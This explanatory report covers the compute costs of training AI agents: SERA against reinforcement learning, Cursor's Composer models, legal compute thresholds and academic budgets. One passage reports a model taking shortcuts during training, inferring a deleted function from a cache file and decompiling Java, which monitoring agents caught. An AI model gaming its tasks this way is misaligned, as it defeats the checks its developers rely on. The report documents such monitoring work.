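The same pipeline can produce thousands of trajectories from a single project, because it needs only functions to start from. A company could use it to train an agent on private code without sending the code to anyone. Shen and colleagues tested single-project training on the three largest projects in SWE-bench Verified, using 8,000 trajectories for each and GLM-4.5-Air as the teacher.

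With 32,000 tokens of context, the student scored 52.2% on Django tasks against the teacher's 51.2%, and 51.1% against 48.9% on the mathematics library Sympy. On Sphinx, a tool for writing documentation, the student scored lower, at 37.1% against 43.5%. With 64,000 tokens, the teacher scored higher on all three, by between 2 and 13 points. The student's advantage is small and limited to the shorter context. Comparing it with a student trained on 10,000 general trajectories is a fairer way to measure the effect of specialisation. The general student scored 45.6% on Django, 6.6 points less than the specialised one.

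Some of that gain may come from the student having trained on fixes for the test issues. The group took its training code from five versions of each project, spread over the years in which those issues arose, and the later versions contain the fixes for earlier issues.

The paper's $1,300 price for specialising a model is closer to the cost of 7,000 trajectories, at its price per trajectory, than to the cost of 8,000. A user would also have to generate more trajectories than that, because most were longer than the student model's 32,768-token limit.

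### Where the 26-fold and 57-fold savings come from

Shen and colleagues say that SERA is 26 times cheaper than reinforcement learning. They compare it with SkyRL-Agent, which other researchers trained from the same model, Qwen 3-32B, in 4,601 H100-hours for $9,202. SkyRL-Agent scored 39.4%. SERA's fitted curve reaches that score at $352. The measured runs on either side scored 38.9% for $280 and 39.7% for $560, which supports the estimate. SkyRL-Agent cost only 4.8 times as much as the stated cost of the full SERA run, but the full run scored ten points higher.

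The other headline figure, that SERA is 57 times cheaper than earlier synthetic data, is harder to interpret. It compares $60 for SERA with $3,395 for SWE-smith, a project that planted bugs and checked the fixes with tests. SWE-smith used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as its teacher, at about $0.52 per trajectory, and the SWE-smith score used in the comparison came from an older student model. When Shen and colleagues gave both methods the same teacher, student and number of examples, SERA scored 30.0% and SWE-smith 25.3%. In a comparison with another bug-based dataset, with Claude 4 Sonnet as the teacher, SERA scored 48.5% and the other dataset 49.9%, though SERA used about 9% fewer examples.

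Replacing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with GLM-4.5-Air as SERA's teacher raised the student's score from 30.0% to 38.5% with a similar number of examples. GLM-4.5-Air is no better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet at the benchmark, but it is much cheaper and its output includes its full reasoning, which closed providers often hide. Removing the reasoning from GLM's trajectories and keeping only the tool calls lowered the student's score from 41% to 23%. Much of the 57-fold saving therefore comes from a better teacher, and SWE-smith's method could use the same one.

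### The reinforcement learning loop

Reinforcement learning does not need a teacher, because the model learns from its own attempts. In the common version called GRPO, each round of training has four steps:

1. The current model attempts each task in a batch several times, often eight.
2. A program scores every attempt, for example 1 if the patch passes the tests and 0 if it fails.
3. The program compares each score with the others for the same task.
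4. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the better attempts and lowers it in the worse ones.

Then the new version of the model writes a fresh set of attempts. The comparison uses a quantity called the advantage:

**advantage = (score − average score for the task) ÷ standard deviation of those scores**

If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task, although the developer has paid for eight attempts. Reinforcement learning is therefore a poor way to train a weak model, which often fails every attempt. An 8-billion-parameter version of SkyRL scores 9.4% on SWE-bench Verified, whereas SERA's 8-billion-parameter model, which was trained to imitate a teacher model, scores 31.7%.

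### Why writing the attempts costs the most

Writing a token takes a third as many operations as training on it, but it can cost more than a third as much because a model writes one token at a time, and the chip must read all the weights from memory for each one. The weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take up 16 gigabytes, which an H100 needs about 5 milliseconds to read. The arithmetic for one token takes about 0.016 milliseconds. A chip that writes a single attempt therefore runs at about 0.3% of its peak speed.

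The remedy is to generate many attempts at once, so that they share each reading of the weights. Long attempts limit how many fit, because the chip must also store intermediate results for every earlier token. For a model built like Qwen3-8B, these results take up nearly 5 gigabytes for an attempt of 32,000 tokens, so an H100 has room for only about 13 such attempts alongside the weights. In training, by contrast, the chip processes all the tokens of a finished attempt in parallel.

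Training an agent adds waiting time, because the model can't continue an attempt while a test runs or a web page loads. Attempts also differ in length, and in a simple system the model can't be updated until the slowest one has finished. These delays make it reasonable for Denain and Wu to assume that reinforcement learning runs at lower utilisation than pretraining.

In *PACT*, Du, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions by calling tools, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning. On one machine with four H200 GPUs, the supervised stage took 1 hour 23 minutes and the reinforcement learning took 11 hours 46 minutes.

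### Sandboxes and task environments

An agent in training will run wrong and sometimes destructive commands, so every attempt needs a sandbox, an isolated copy of a computer that the developer can reset. Xu and colleagues trained a coding agent on 16 tasks per round with eight attempts at each, which takes 128 sandboxes. Each sandbox needs the right version of the project, the libraries it depends on, and working tests.

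SERA eliminates only part of this work. Nobody has to get the tests running or add bugs that make them fail, but the teacher model still runs commands in an isolated copy of each project.

Reinforcement learning also needs a reliable way to score each attempt, because the model learns whatever earns a high score, as Gnani found when its model began to answer in the wrong language. Building tasks with such scoring is slow. Hu and colleagues started with the 184 tasks in MyPCBench and had a language model turn each into a series of steps that a program could execute and check. Only 135 passed the checks. The group combined these into 477 longer tasks, and in one round it ran 17,857 trials with deliberate errors to see whether the checks detected them. The language model fees were less than $300, so nearly all the cost must have been the researchers' time, for which the paper gives no figure.

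Shen and colleagues estimate that reinforcement learning for coding agents takes at least 12 people, at least 64 GPUs, and months of engineering. They make this estimate while arguing for a cheaper alternative, and some recent projects have managed with much less hardware.

### What small training runs have cost

The table prices every chip at $2 an hour to make the runs comparable. Du et al. and Xu et al. used H200s, which can cost twice that.

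| Agent | Training | GPU-hours | Cost | Score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-billion-parameter tool user (Du and colleagues) | Reinforcement learning | 58 | $116 | 25.9 to 32.7 |
| The same model | Reinforcement learning guided by expert trajectories | 65 | $130 | 25.9 to 35.8 |
| 8-billion-parameter coding agent (Xu and colleagues) | Reinforcement learning | 288 | $576 | 26.6 to 28.0 |
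| The same model | Reinforcement learning with a second objective | 288 | $576 | 26.6 to 30.2 |
| 35-billion-parameter computer user (Hu and colleagues) | Supervised fine-tuning | 1,152 | $2,304 | 9.2 to 24.5 |
| SkyRL-Agent, 32 billion parameters | Reinforcement learning | 4,601 | $9,202 | 24.4 to 39.4 |
| DeepSWE, 32 billion parameters | Reinforcement learning | 9,180 | $18,360 | 24.4 to 42.2 |

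The coding agents' scores are for SWE-bench Verified. The tool user's scores are averages over three tool-calling tests, and the computer user's are for MyPCBench.

The smallest runs are cheap because small models write short attempts. Du and colleagues limited each attempt to ten rounds of tool use. Their guided run produced about 49,000 attempts and used less than five GPU-seconds on each, including the model updates. SERA's teacher model has 110 billion parameters, and its attempts ran up to 115 steps and took nearly four GPU-minutes each.

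Xu and colleagues spent $576 on ordinary reinforcement learning and gained only 1.4 points, which is close to the typical noise between repeats. They got a larger gain by adding a second objective, in which the model sees a patch and two very similar trajectories and must pick the one that produced the patch. This is meant to teach the model to notice small but decisive details in a long record. They also started from a model that others had already fine-tuned for coding. The same 288 GPU-hours of ordinary reinforcement learning raised the score of the general-purpose Qwen3-8B only from 5.0% to 6.2%.

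Supervised training can also make a model worse. When Du and colleagues fine-tuned their 4-billion-parameter model on expert trajectories alone, its average score fell from 25.9 to 22.7. They think imitation made the model rely too much on one way of solving each task. Their own method, PACT, has the model attempt each task without help and uses the expert trajectories only when updating the model, relying less on direct imitation as training goes on. Preparing those trajectories cost about $100 in fees for using larger models, nearly as much as the chip time.

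The kind of trajectory also matters. Hu and colleagues collected cases in which agents had made a mistake and carried on without noticing. They gave a model hints about the mistake until it completed the task, removed the hints, and trained on the 8,577 resulting recoveries. This raised the score on MyPCBench from 9.2% to 24.5%. The same amount of training on trajectories without mistakes raised it only to 13.8%.

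Producing the data for the computer-use agent probably cost far more than training it, which took 1,152 GPU-hours. Hu and colleagues used a stronger teacher 3,350 times, for about $4,700, and their procedure allowed each use only after the base model had failed 24 times. That implies about 80,000 failed attempts, which the paper does not list in its GPU-hours.

### The limit set by the teacher

Shen and colleagues conclude that much of the complexity in earlier pipelines is unnecessary. The evidence supports this for a student model that still performs well below its teacher. SERA-32B outperforms the models from both reinforcement learning projects that started from the same base model, at a lower cost and without tests.

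But they concede that reinforcement learning may be the only way forward where no stronger teacher exists, because a student rarely surpasses its teacher. Their results show signs of this limit. The student taught by GLM-4.5-Air reached 46.6%, close to its teacher's 50.5%, and its scores had begun to level off. The student taught by GLM-4.6, which scores 60.8%, reached 49.5%. They add that correct code may start to matter once a student has learned the basics of navigating a project, but they could not test this at their scale.

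The 26-fold saving over reinforcement learning also leaves out the cost of the teacher model. A group that can download GLM-4.5-Air does get this saving, but the figure doesn't measure the cost of producing the first model with a given ability.

A group that only wants a working coding agent may do better to skip the training. In the same test, GLM-4.6, the teacher model, scores 11 points higher than SERA-32B in a plain scaffold and costs $0.11 per attempt. The $4,300 spent on training SERA-32B would buy about 38,000 of those attempts. Training makes more sense for a group that has private code, has to run the agent on a single chip, or wants to study how training changes an agent's behaviour.

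## When does adapting a model cost as much as training one?

The adaptations described so far were cheap because they used far fewer tokens than pretraining does. Larger adaptations can cost as much as training from scratch, or more. In 2026 Cursor, an American company that sells a code editor with built-in AI agents, adapted a free base model and, by its own account, used several times as much computation as the original developer had used to train it.

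### Composer 2

Cursor's editor runs models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which also compete with Cursor, so the company began training its own coding models, called Composer. The first two versions relied on reinforcement learning alone. Cursor reports that it used more than 20 times as much reinforcement learning for Composer 1.5 as for Composer 1. According to Digital Applied, a marketing agency, the reinforcement learning for Composer 1.5 took more computation than pretraining the base model.

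Composer 2 followed in March 2026. Its base was Kimi K2.5, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Cursor did not mention Kimi at the launch and confirmed using it only after users found references to it. Moonshot said in a statement, reproduced in Willison (2026), that Cursor had access through an authorised commercial partnership, and described Cursor's reinforcement learning as "high-compute".

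Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the training in detail but doesn't give the total computation used. The first stage was continued pretraining, mostly on code. Cursor did most of this stage on texts of 32,000 tokens, then extended the length to 256,000 and finished with a short round of supervised fine-tuning. Federico Cassano, who led the research, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that this stage was almost on the scale of pretraining.

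Cursor used a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, to test whether this expensive stage was worthwhile. The team continued the model's pretraining with three different amounts of computation, fine-tuned each version on the same small dataset, and then gave all three the same run of reinforcement learning. The versions that predicted code with less error before reinforcement learning earned higher rewards after it. Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, summarises this as better base knowledge "reliably translating into a better agent". That is a strong conclusion to draw from three versions of one model. The comparison also stopped after a fixed number of steps, so the weaker versions might have caught up with more training. Still, the result gave Cursor a reason to spend on both stages, not just reinforcement learning.

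In the second stage, the model worked through coding tasks in copies of real Cursor sessions, and never trained on the same task twice. Cursor's sandbox system can manage hundreds of thousands of isolated machines in each cluster. The model's average success rate rose, and so did its chance of solving a task at least once in several attempts. The second increase is evidence against some researchers' view that reinforcement learning only makes a model choose more consistently among solutions it could already find, because that should barely change the chance of at least one success.

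This stage does not need all its chips in one place. A single tightly linked cluster did the training, while clusters in the United States and Europe generated the attempts. Those clusters needed a new version of the weights, about a terabyte, every few minutes, but the system sent only the changes, a few gigabytes each time. When demand was low, Cursor also borrowed chips that normally served customers. According to Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI, which ran the generation, a tightly linked cluster twice as large would have been much harder to find.

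The table compares Composer 2 with its base model. Cursor ran both models in its own scaffold, and the last column gives Moonshot's figures for Kimi.

| Test | Kimi K2.5, Cursor's scaffold | Composer 2 | Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | 61.3 | none |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 61.7 | 50.8 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.7 | 73.0 |

The largest gain is on CursorBench, a private test that Cursor built from its own engineers' sessions and that closely resembles the training. SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers bug fixes in several programming languages, shows almost no gain over Moonshot's own figure. The gain of 11 to 14 points on Terminal-Bench is the best evidence of a general improvement.

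### How much of the computation was Cursor's

After the launch, Cursor's vice president Lee Robinson said that about a quarter of the computation spent on the final model came from the base, according to Dataconomy. For the next version, Composer 2.5, Cursor's *Composer* page puts the company's own share at 85%. If b is the base's share of the total, then

**Cursor's computation ÷ the base's computation = (1 − b) ÷ b**

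This gives 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 for Composer 2 and 0.85 ÷ 0.15 = 5.7 for Composer 2.5.

Cursor has published only percentages, but Moonshot's token counts allow a rough estimate in FLOP. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens and then continued on about 15 trillion more to make K2.5. By the factor-of-6 rule, 32 billion active parameters and 30.5 trillion tokens take about 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. On H100s at 40% utilisation and $2 an hour, that is 4.1 million GPU-hours and $8 million. The same assumptions give these figures for Cursor's part:

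| Model | Base's share | Cursor's share | Cursor's computation (FLOP) | H100-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | 25% | 75% | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 12 million | $25 million |
| Composer 2.5 | 15% | 85% | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 23 million | $47 million |

Cursor had the hardware for this. Cassano says the company has tens of thousands of GPUs, and 20,000 H100s would do Composer 2's share in about 26 days. Cursor used B300s, which are much faster.

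Most of the computation probably went into reinforcement learning. Three times the computation used to train the base model would be enough for continued pretraining on about 92 trillion tokens, and Cassano's description of the scale as "almost" that of pretraining suggests far fewer.

The dollar figures are less certain than the ratios, and the ratios themselves depend on what Cursor counted:

- **The base.** The chart for Composer 2.5 lists Kimi K2 and K2.5 separately, and Build Fast with AI reads the two bars as 7.5% each. The equal bars fit Moonshot's token counts. Robinson did not explain what the quarter for Composer 2 covered. If it was only the K2.5 stage, Cursor spent 1.5 times the full base's computation, not three times.
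- **The attempts.** Cassano says that with efficient software, writing the attempts should take about a third as many GPUs as training on them. Less efficient systems can need twice as many GPUs for writing as for training. Cursor does not say whether its percentages include this work.
- **The precision.** Cursor did much of its arithmetic in the faster 4-bit and 8-bit formats, so a share of the FLOP could be larger than the matching share of the cost.
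- **Earlier versions.** Cursor built Composer 2.5 from the same Kimi checkpoint as Composer 2. The 85% could be a fresh start from that checkpoint or could include the training of Composer 2.

Some press reports added to the confusion about Robinson's figure. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) gave it as a quarter of the pretraining, which would leave out reinforcement learning, but Robinson was referring to all the computation spent on the final model.

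### Why the training kept growing

Composer began to solve most of its problems during training. A model learns nothing from a task it always solves, so Cursor had to keep making harder ones. *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it did for Composer 2. In one kind of task, an agent deletes a feature from a working program, and the model must rebuild it so that the program's tests pass.

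Such tasks also need monitoring for shortcuts. In one case the model worked out a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. In another it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a missing interface. Cursor caught both with monitoring agents, which add to the cost of a run.

Long attempts also make each score less informative. If an agent calls a tool that does not exist and then makes hundreds of correct calls, the mistake barely affects the final score. For Composer 2.5, Cursor therefore inserted a short hint where the mistake occurred, such as a list of the available tools, and looked at how it changed the model's next-token probabilities. Cursor then trained the model to move towards those probabilities without the hint. This is on-policy distillation in which the teacher is the same model with the hint.

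Composer 2.5 scored 69.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, up from 61.7%. This matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 but was well below the 82.7% scored by OpenAI's GPT-5.5. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, cites independent tests in which an average task cost $0.44 with Composer 2.5 in its fast mode and $4.14 with Opus 4.7 at its highest setting. A heavily adapted open-weight model could thus come close to the leading closed models of the time in one field, using another developer's pretraining and tens of millions of dollars of computation.

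### Why Cursor began training from scratch

Cassano explains that Cursor started by adapting an existing model because that was the quickest way to give users a useful one. Learning to pretrain before working up to reinforcement learning would have taken much longer. Even before Composer 2.5, Cassano hoped that later versions would use Cursor's own base model.

By then, starting from a free base model saved Cursor little computation. If Cursor had paid for a run like Kimi K2.5's itself, its computing bill for Composer 2.5 would have risen by 15 ÷ 85, or about 18%. The full saving was larger, because Moonshot had also paid for the research behind the base model, which costs much more than the final pretraining run. But a company that spends about six times as much on adapting a model as it cost to train the base has much less reason to accept another developer's choice of size and design.

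When Cursor announced a partnership with Musk's SpaceX in April 2026, it said it had been "bottlenecked by compute". The deal gave Cursor the use of the Colossus data centres and gave SpaceX the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion, or to pay $10 billion for the joint work. When it released Composer 2.5, Cursor announced that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, as Musk's xAI is now called, using ten times as much total computation. According to The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model*, a co-founder said at a company event that the model would use ten to twenty times as much and would be ready within weeks.

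That model was almost certainly Grok 4.5, which the two companies released on 8 July 2026. Cursor's *Grok 4.5 is now available!* calls it the company's first model trained with SpaceXAI and says it started from a newly pretrained mixture-of-experts model. The timing fits, and so does the scope, since the co-founder had promised a model for more than coding. Press reports put the model at about 1.5 trillion parameters and its training cluster at anywhere from tens of thousands of GPUs to more than 100,000. Cursor's announcements give neither figure.

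If "ten times" refers to the total compute for Composer 2.5, including Kimi's part, Grok 4.5 took about 3.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, close to Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. At $2 an hour per H100, that would cost about $550 million, compared with $55 million for Composer 2.5. Pretraining a model like Kimi K2.5 would have added only $8 million, so nearly all of the increase comes from the project's larger scale.

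Cursor (2026) announced on 14 August, two days after the release of Grok 4.6, that SpaceX had completed its purchase of the company. *SpaceXAI and Cursor's first joint AI model could ship today* (Constantin, 2026) described the purchase as an all-stock deal worth $60 billion. In July, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) had called the acquisition complete when SpaceX had only agreed to it.

Cursor still does some adaptation. After pretraining, Grok 4.5 went through further training on trillions of tokens of Cursor's data and then reinforcement learning, in the same order as Composer 2. Unlike Composer 2's base, Grok 4.5's comes from a partner in the same group. In *Introducing Grok 4.5*, Cursor also promises new models of Composer's size but doesn't say what base they will use.

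### Reinforcement learning at other companies

Other developers have also raised their spending on reinforcement learning, though few have published figures. DeepSeek has done so for several models. Post-training took 0.2% as many GPU-hours as pretraining for DeepSeek-V3. For R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained from V3's base, reinforcement learning took about 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the total for V3's pretraining. In December 2025, DeepSeek reported that the post-training budget for V3.2 was more than 10% of the cost of pretraining. In July 2025, xAI described its reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as being at pretraining scale.

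| Model | Year | Later training relative to pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 2025 | 3.75% |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | about 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2025 | more than 10% |
| Composer 2 | 2026 | about 300% |
| Composer 2.5 | 2026 | about 570% |

The Composer figures include continued pretraining, and they are high partly because the base model, Kimi K2.5, took roughly an eightieth of the computation of Grok 4. If half of Grok 4's computation went to reinforcement learning, xAI used more than seven times as much computation on that stage as Cursor used for all of its training of Composer 2.5. A developer can therefore reach a high ratio with a modest amount of computation if the base model took little to train.

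How much a developer gains from this spending is the subject of *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues at Meta and several universities. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $800,000 at $2 an hour, to compare recipes for reinforcement learning. They found that the success rate on held-out problems follows an S-shaped curve:

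**R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)ᴮ)**

R₀ is the success rate before training, C is the amount of computation used, and A is the ceiling that the recipe approaches. M is the computation needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If B is 1, M gives 50% of the gain, twice M 67%, four times M 80% and eight times M 89%. Cassano describes the same pattern less formally, saying that the model improves very quickly at first and that each later improvement takes a lot of computation.

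Adaptation can be cheap or expensive, depending on how far along the curve a developer goes. A small group can get the rapid early gains for a few hundred or a few thousand dollars, as in some of the runs in the previous section. A company competing on the last few points keeps spending well after the curve flattens.

Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of a 100,000-GPU-hour run on an 8-billion-parameter model, and it predicted the second half well. They also found that recipes differ in their ceilings, so more computation cannot always make up for a poor recipe. Calculating the model's final layer more precisely, for example, raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. A larger mixture-of-experts model overtook the 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth of the reinforcement-learning computation. This result supports Cursor's decision to move to a larger base instead of training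 Kimi K2.5 for longer. But the study mainly used maths problems with answers that a program can check, and long agent tasks may follow a different curve.

### How the law counts later training

When lawmakers base developers' duties on the amount of computation used in training, they have to decide who counts as the developer of an adapted model. The European Union and California do this differently.

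The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, such as documenting it and having a copyright policy. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission proposed that a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model if its own training uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. Its duties then cover only the modification. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of a fixed threshold instead. The threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP if the original is a model with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models, and 10²³ FLOP otherwise. The one-third figure indicates how the Commission will read the Act and does not bind the courts.

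Based on the reported splits, Composer 2's ratio of 3 is nine times the threshold, and Composer 2.5's ratio of 5.7 is 17 times. Even if Robinson's quarter covered only the K2.5 stage, Composer 2's ratio would still be more than four times the threshold. Evon falls below the threshold because all of Gnani's recorded training comes to between 8% and 13% of the estimated GPU-hours for Evon's base model.

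This is only arithmetic on a company's public statements, and Cursor's legal position would depend on other facts, including whether a model specialized for coding counts as a general-purpose model. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger told Bloomberg that Composer 2 could not do taxes or write poems. But it started from a general model, and Cassano says its training data included web text.

The test is relative, so the cost of crossing the threshold depends on the base model. Under the usual assumptions, a third of the training computation costs about $2.7 million for Kimi K2.5 and $500,000 for the hypothetical 30-billion-parameter model. A company could spend more than $200 million adapting a model like Grok 4 and remain below the threshold.

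The Act also presumes that a model has systemic risk if its cumulative training computation exceeds an absolute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. By the estimates above, Kimi K2.5 is below that threshold at 5.9 × 10²⁴, while the totals for Composer 2 and 2.5 are above it, at about 2.3 × 10²⁵ and 3.9 × 10²⁵. Heavy adaptation can therefore put a model over the threshold even if its base was under it.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the safety of the largest models, uses a single absolute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The wording leaves some doubt about whether a company must add another developer's pretraining compute to its own. Composer 2.5 is below the threshold either way, since its total including pretraining is less than half of 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 4.5 would be above the threshold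 at either end of the co-founder's range.

New York's RAISE Act has the same 10²⁶ threshold, and its amended version follows California's law closely. The version the legislature first passed in 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in computation. That clause addressed a weakness of counting FLOP, since a student model can acquire much of its teacher's ability with very little training of its own.

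## Which research groups can build agents, and with what budget?

In late 2026, a doctoral student with $1,000 can build a capable agent, because companies sell access to the best models by the token and the student only has to write the scaffold. Groups with larger budgets mainly gain control over the model's weights, and they rarely build a better agent unless they can spend tens of millions of dollars.

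The table sorts computing budgets into four levels, priced at $2 per H100-hour. It leaves out salaries, which cost more than the chips in most small projects.

| Computing budget | H100-hours | Main route to an agent | Example of a training run | Who has this much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About $1,000 | 500 | A scaffold around a hosted model, or reinforcement learning on a small open-weight model | 4-billion-parameter tool user, $116 | Doctoral student |
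| $10,000–100,000 | 5,000–50,000 | Fine-tuning or reinforcement learning on a model of about 30 billion parameters | DeepSWE, $18,360 | University laboratory, small start-up |
| $1–10 million | 0.5–5 million | Long further training of a large open-weight model | Olmo 3 (from scratch, not an agent), $2.75 million | Nonprofit institute, national programme, funded start-up |
| $100 million and more | Over 50 million | The developer's own base model, then reinforcement learning on a similar scale | Grok 4, about $700 million | Frontier company |

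### What each budget buys

At the prices in published tests, $1,000 pays for about 700 attempts at everyday computer tasks with GPT 5.5, or 9,000 attempts at fixing software bugs with the open-weight GLM-4.6. A student who wants to change a model's weights can afford several reinforcement learning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, or one run on an 8-billion-parameter coding agent. The trained agents are much weaker than the hosted ones. The 8-billion-parameter agent solved 30% of SWE-bench Verified, while Claude Opus 4.6 solved 81%.

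A university laboratory with $10,000 to $100,000 can train agents of about 30 billion parameters, such as DeepSWE or SERA. A budget near the top of this range also covers the trial runs and failed attempts that such a project involves.

A nonprofit with a few million dollars can train a base model from scratch, as Ai2 did with Olmo 3. If it wants an agent, it would do better to download a stronger base model and spend the money on agent training. Even $8 million of further training would be only a third of what Cursor's part of training Composer 2 would cost at the same prices.

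Governments that want a model for their own languages usually adapt an open-weight one. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) puts the cost at single-digit millions of dollars per model, but the recorded training for Gnani's Evon would cost only $106,000. The paper gives orders of magnitude without a breakdown, so its figure may include staff, data and discarded runs.

Cursor's two Composer models, at an estimated $25 million and $47 million, fall between the last two levels in the table. Training Grok 4 would take about 350 million H100-hours, which would cost $700 million at the table's price, though Epoch AI's own estimate is $490 million. So $100 million would rent a seventh of the chip time, and a frontier company also has to pay for the research behind such a run. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI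 had computing power equal to 1.7 million H100s, Anthropic probably more than a million, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. OpenAI's chips could supply the GPU-hours covered by Olmo 3's $2.75 million cost in about 50 minutes.

### What academic researchers have

Universities once built most of the largest models. Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, studied 650 models that were highly cited, historically important or the best of their time. They called a model large-scale if it used more training computation than three quarters of its contemporaries. Academic laboratories produced about 65% of the large-scale models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. By 2022, teams working only in industry produced 81%.

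The same study compared the hardware reported in 2,333 papers from NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine learning conference. On average, teams with industry authors reported hardware about five times as powerful as academic teams did. The two groups overlapped a lot, but about 30% of the industry teams had more powerful hardware than the best-equipped academic team.

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports an April 2024 survey of 50 academics at 35 institutions, most of them doctoral students. The typical respondent could use one to eight GPUs for days at a time, and some could keep four for weeks. Only 10% had access to H100s, then the newest type, and 85% had no budget for renting chips. The survey spread through social media and academic chat groups, so it may over-represent people who were unhappy with their computing resources.

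Using four A100s for five days takes 480 GPU-hours, which cost about $860 at $1.79 an hour. A typical academic experiment in 2024 therefore needed roughly the $1,000 budget in the table, though a laboratory that owns its chips can run many such experiments in a year. Owning chips also explains some of the missing rental budgets. Khandelwal and colleagues found that a machine with eight A100s cost under $200,000 to buy and about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years. If the purchased machine never stood idle over those five years, it would cost $0.57 per GPU-hour, before electricity and staff.

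Khandelwal and colleagues then tested how much pretraining such hardware allows. Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, was originally trained on 64 GPUs for three days. They tried thousands of combinations of software settings and found one that would train it on four A100s in 18 days, less than half the GPU-days of the original run. With default settings, it would have taken 41 days. These are projections from a few timed training steps, so they leave out crashes and restarts. The 6.9-billion-parameter version would still take 170 days on the same four GPUs.

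*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a later and larger study, also found that accepted papers used a median of four GPUs. It covered 5,889 papers about large general-purpose models from eight conferences between 2022 and 2024, and surveyed 229 first authors. Projects in the survey had a median of four contributors and lasted a median of 123 days. Running four A100s continuously for that long would cost about $21,000, which is probably an upper limit for the typical project, since few groups keep their chips busy all the time.

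Papers often understate how many GPUs the research used. Where Hao and colleagues could compare a paper with its author's survey answer, 46% of authors said they had used more GPUs than the paper reported, and 15% said fewer. Some authors had not counted the GPUs used for experiments they left out of the paper.

*More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao et al., 2026) extends the record to 2025 with 13,921 papers from three conferences on language processing. It measures each paper's computing power as the number of GPUs in its largest setup multiplied by the chip's peak speed. The median rose 14-fold, from 91 trillion FLOP/s in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025, equal to the peak speed of four A100s. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025.

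Few university groups now produce prominent models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses Epoch AI's hand-picked list of notable models. For 2025, the list has 87 models from industry, five from collaborations between industry and universities, and one from a university alone. Selection depends partly on a model being the best of its kind, so a cheap, well-documented model like Puro-2B is unlikely to qualify. The count therefore doesn't measure how many groups can train a model at all.

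Academics still write most of the research. Of the papers Hao and colleagues collected, including some that were rejected, 4,851 had a senior author at a university and 1,425 had one at a company. Only 13% of the papers were about pretraining, and those used significantly more GPUs than the others. Most academics in the field therefore study or adapt models that companies have built.

The gap in research spending between universities is growing too. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that yearly research spending at the 90th percentile of American computing departments with doctoral programmes rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million in the most recent year, while spending at the 25th percentile hardly changed. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main public funder of such research, made about 20% fewer new grants in the 2025 financial year, although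 its total funding held steady.

### Public computing

Several governments give researchers time on shared machines. The US government started a pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024 for researchers and teachers at universities, nonprofits and smaller institutions. Federal agencies and more than 25 private partners, including Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft, provide computing, data and software. Allen and Taufer report that the pilot supported about 900 teams and educators in its first two and a half years. Many apply AI to other sciences, such as one project described in NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* that trains a model to identify farm pests.

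The pilot is now becoming a permanent programme. In September 2026, NSF awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run it (Bruch, 2026). According to GrantExec's listing of the original call for proposals, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, the award covers operations, management and coordination but not research or new hardware. How much computing researchers get will therefore depend on other budgets and on what companies contribute.

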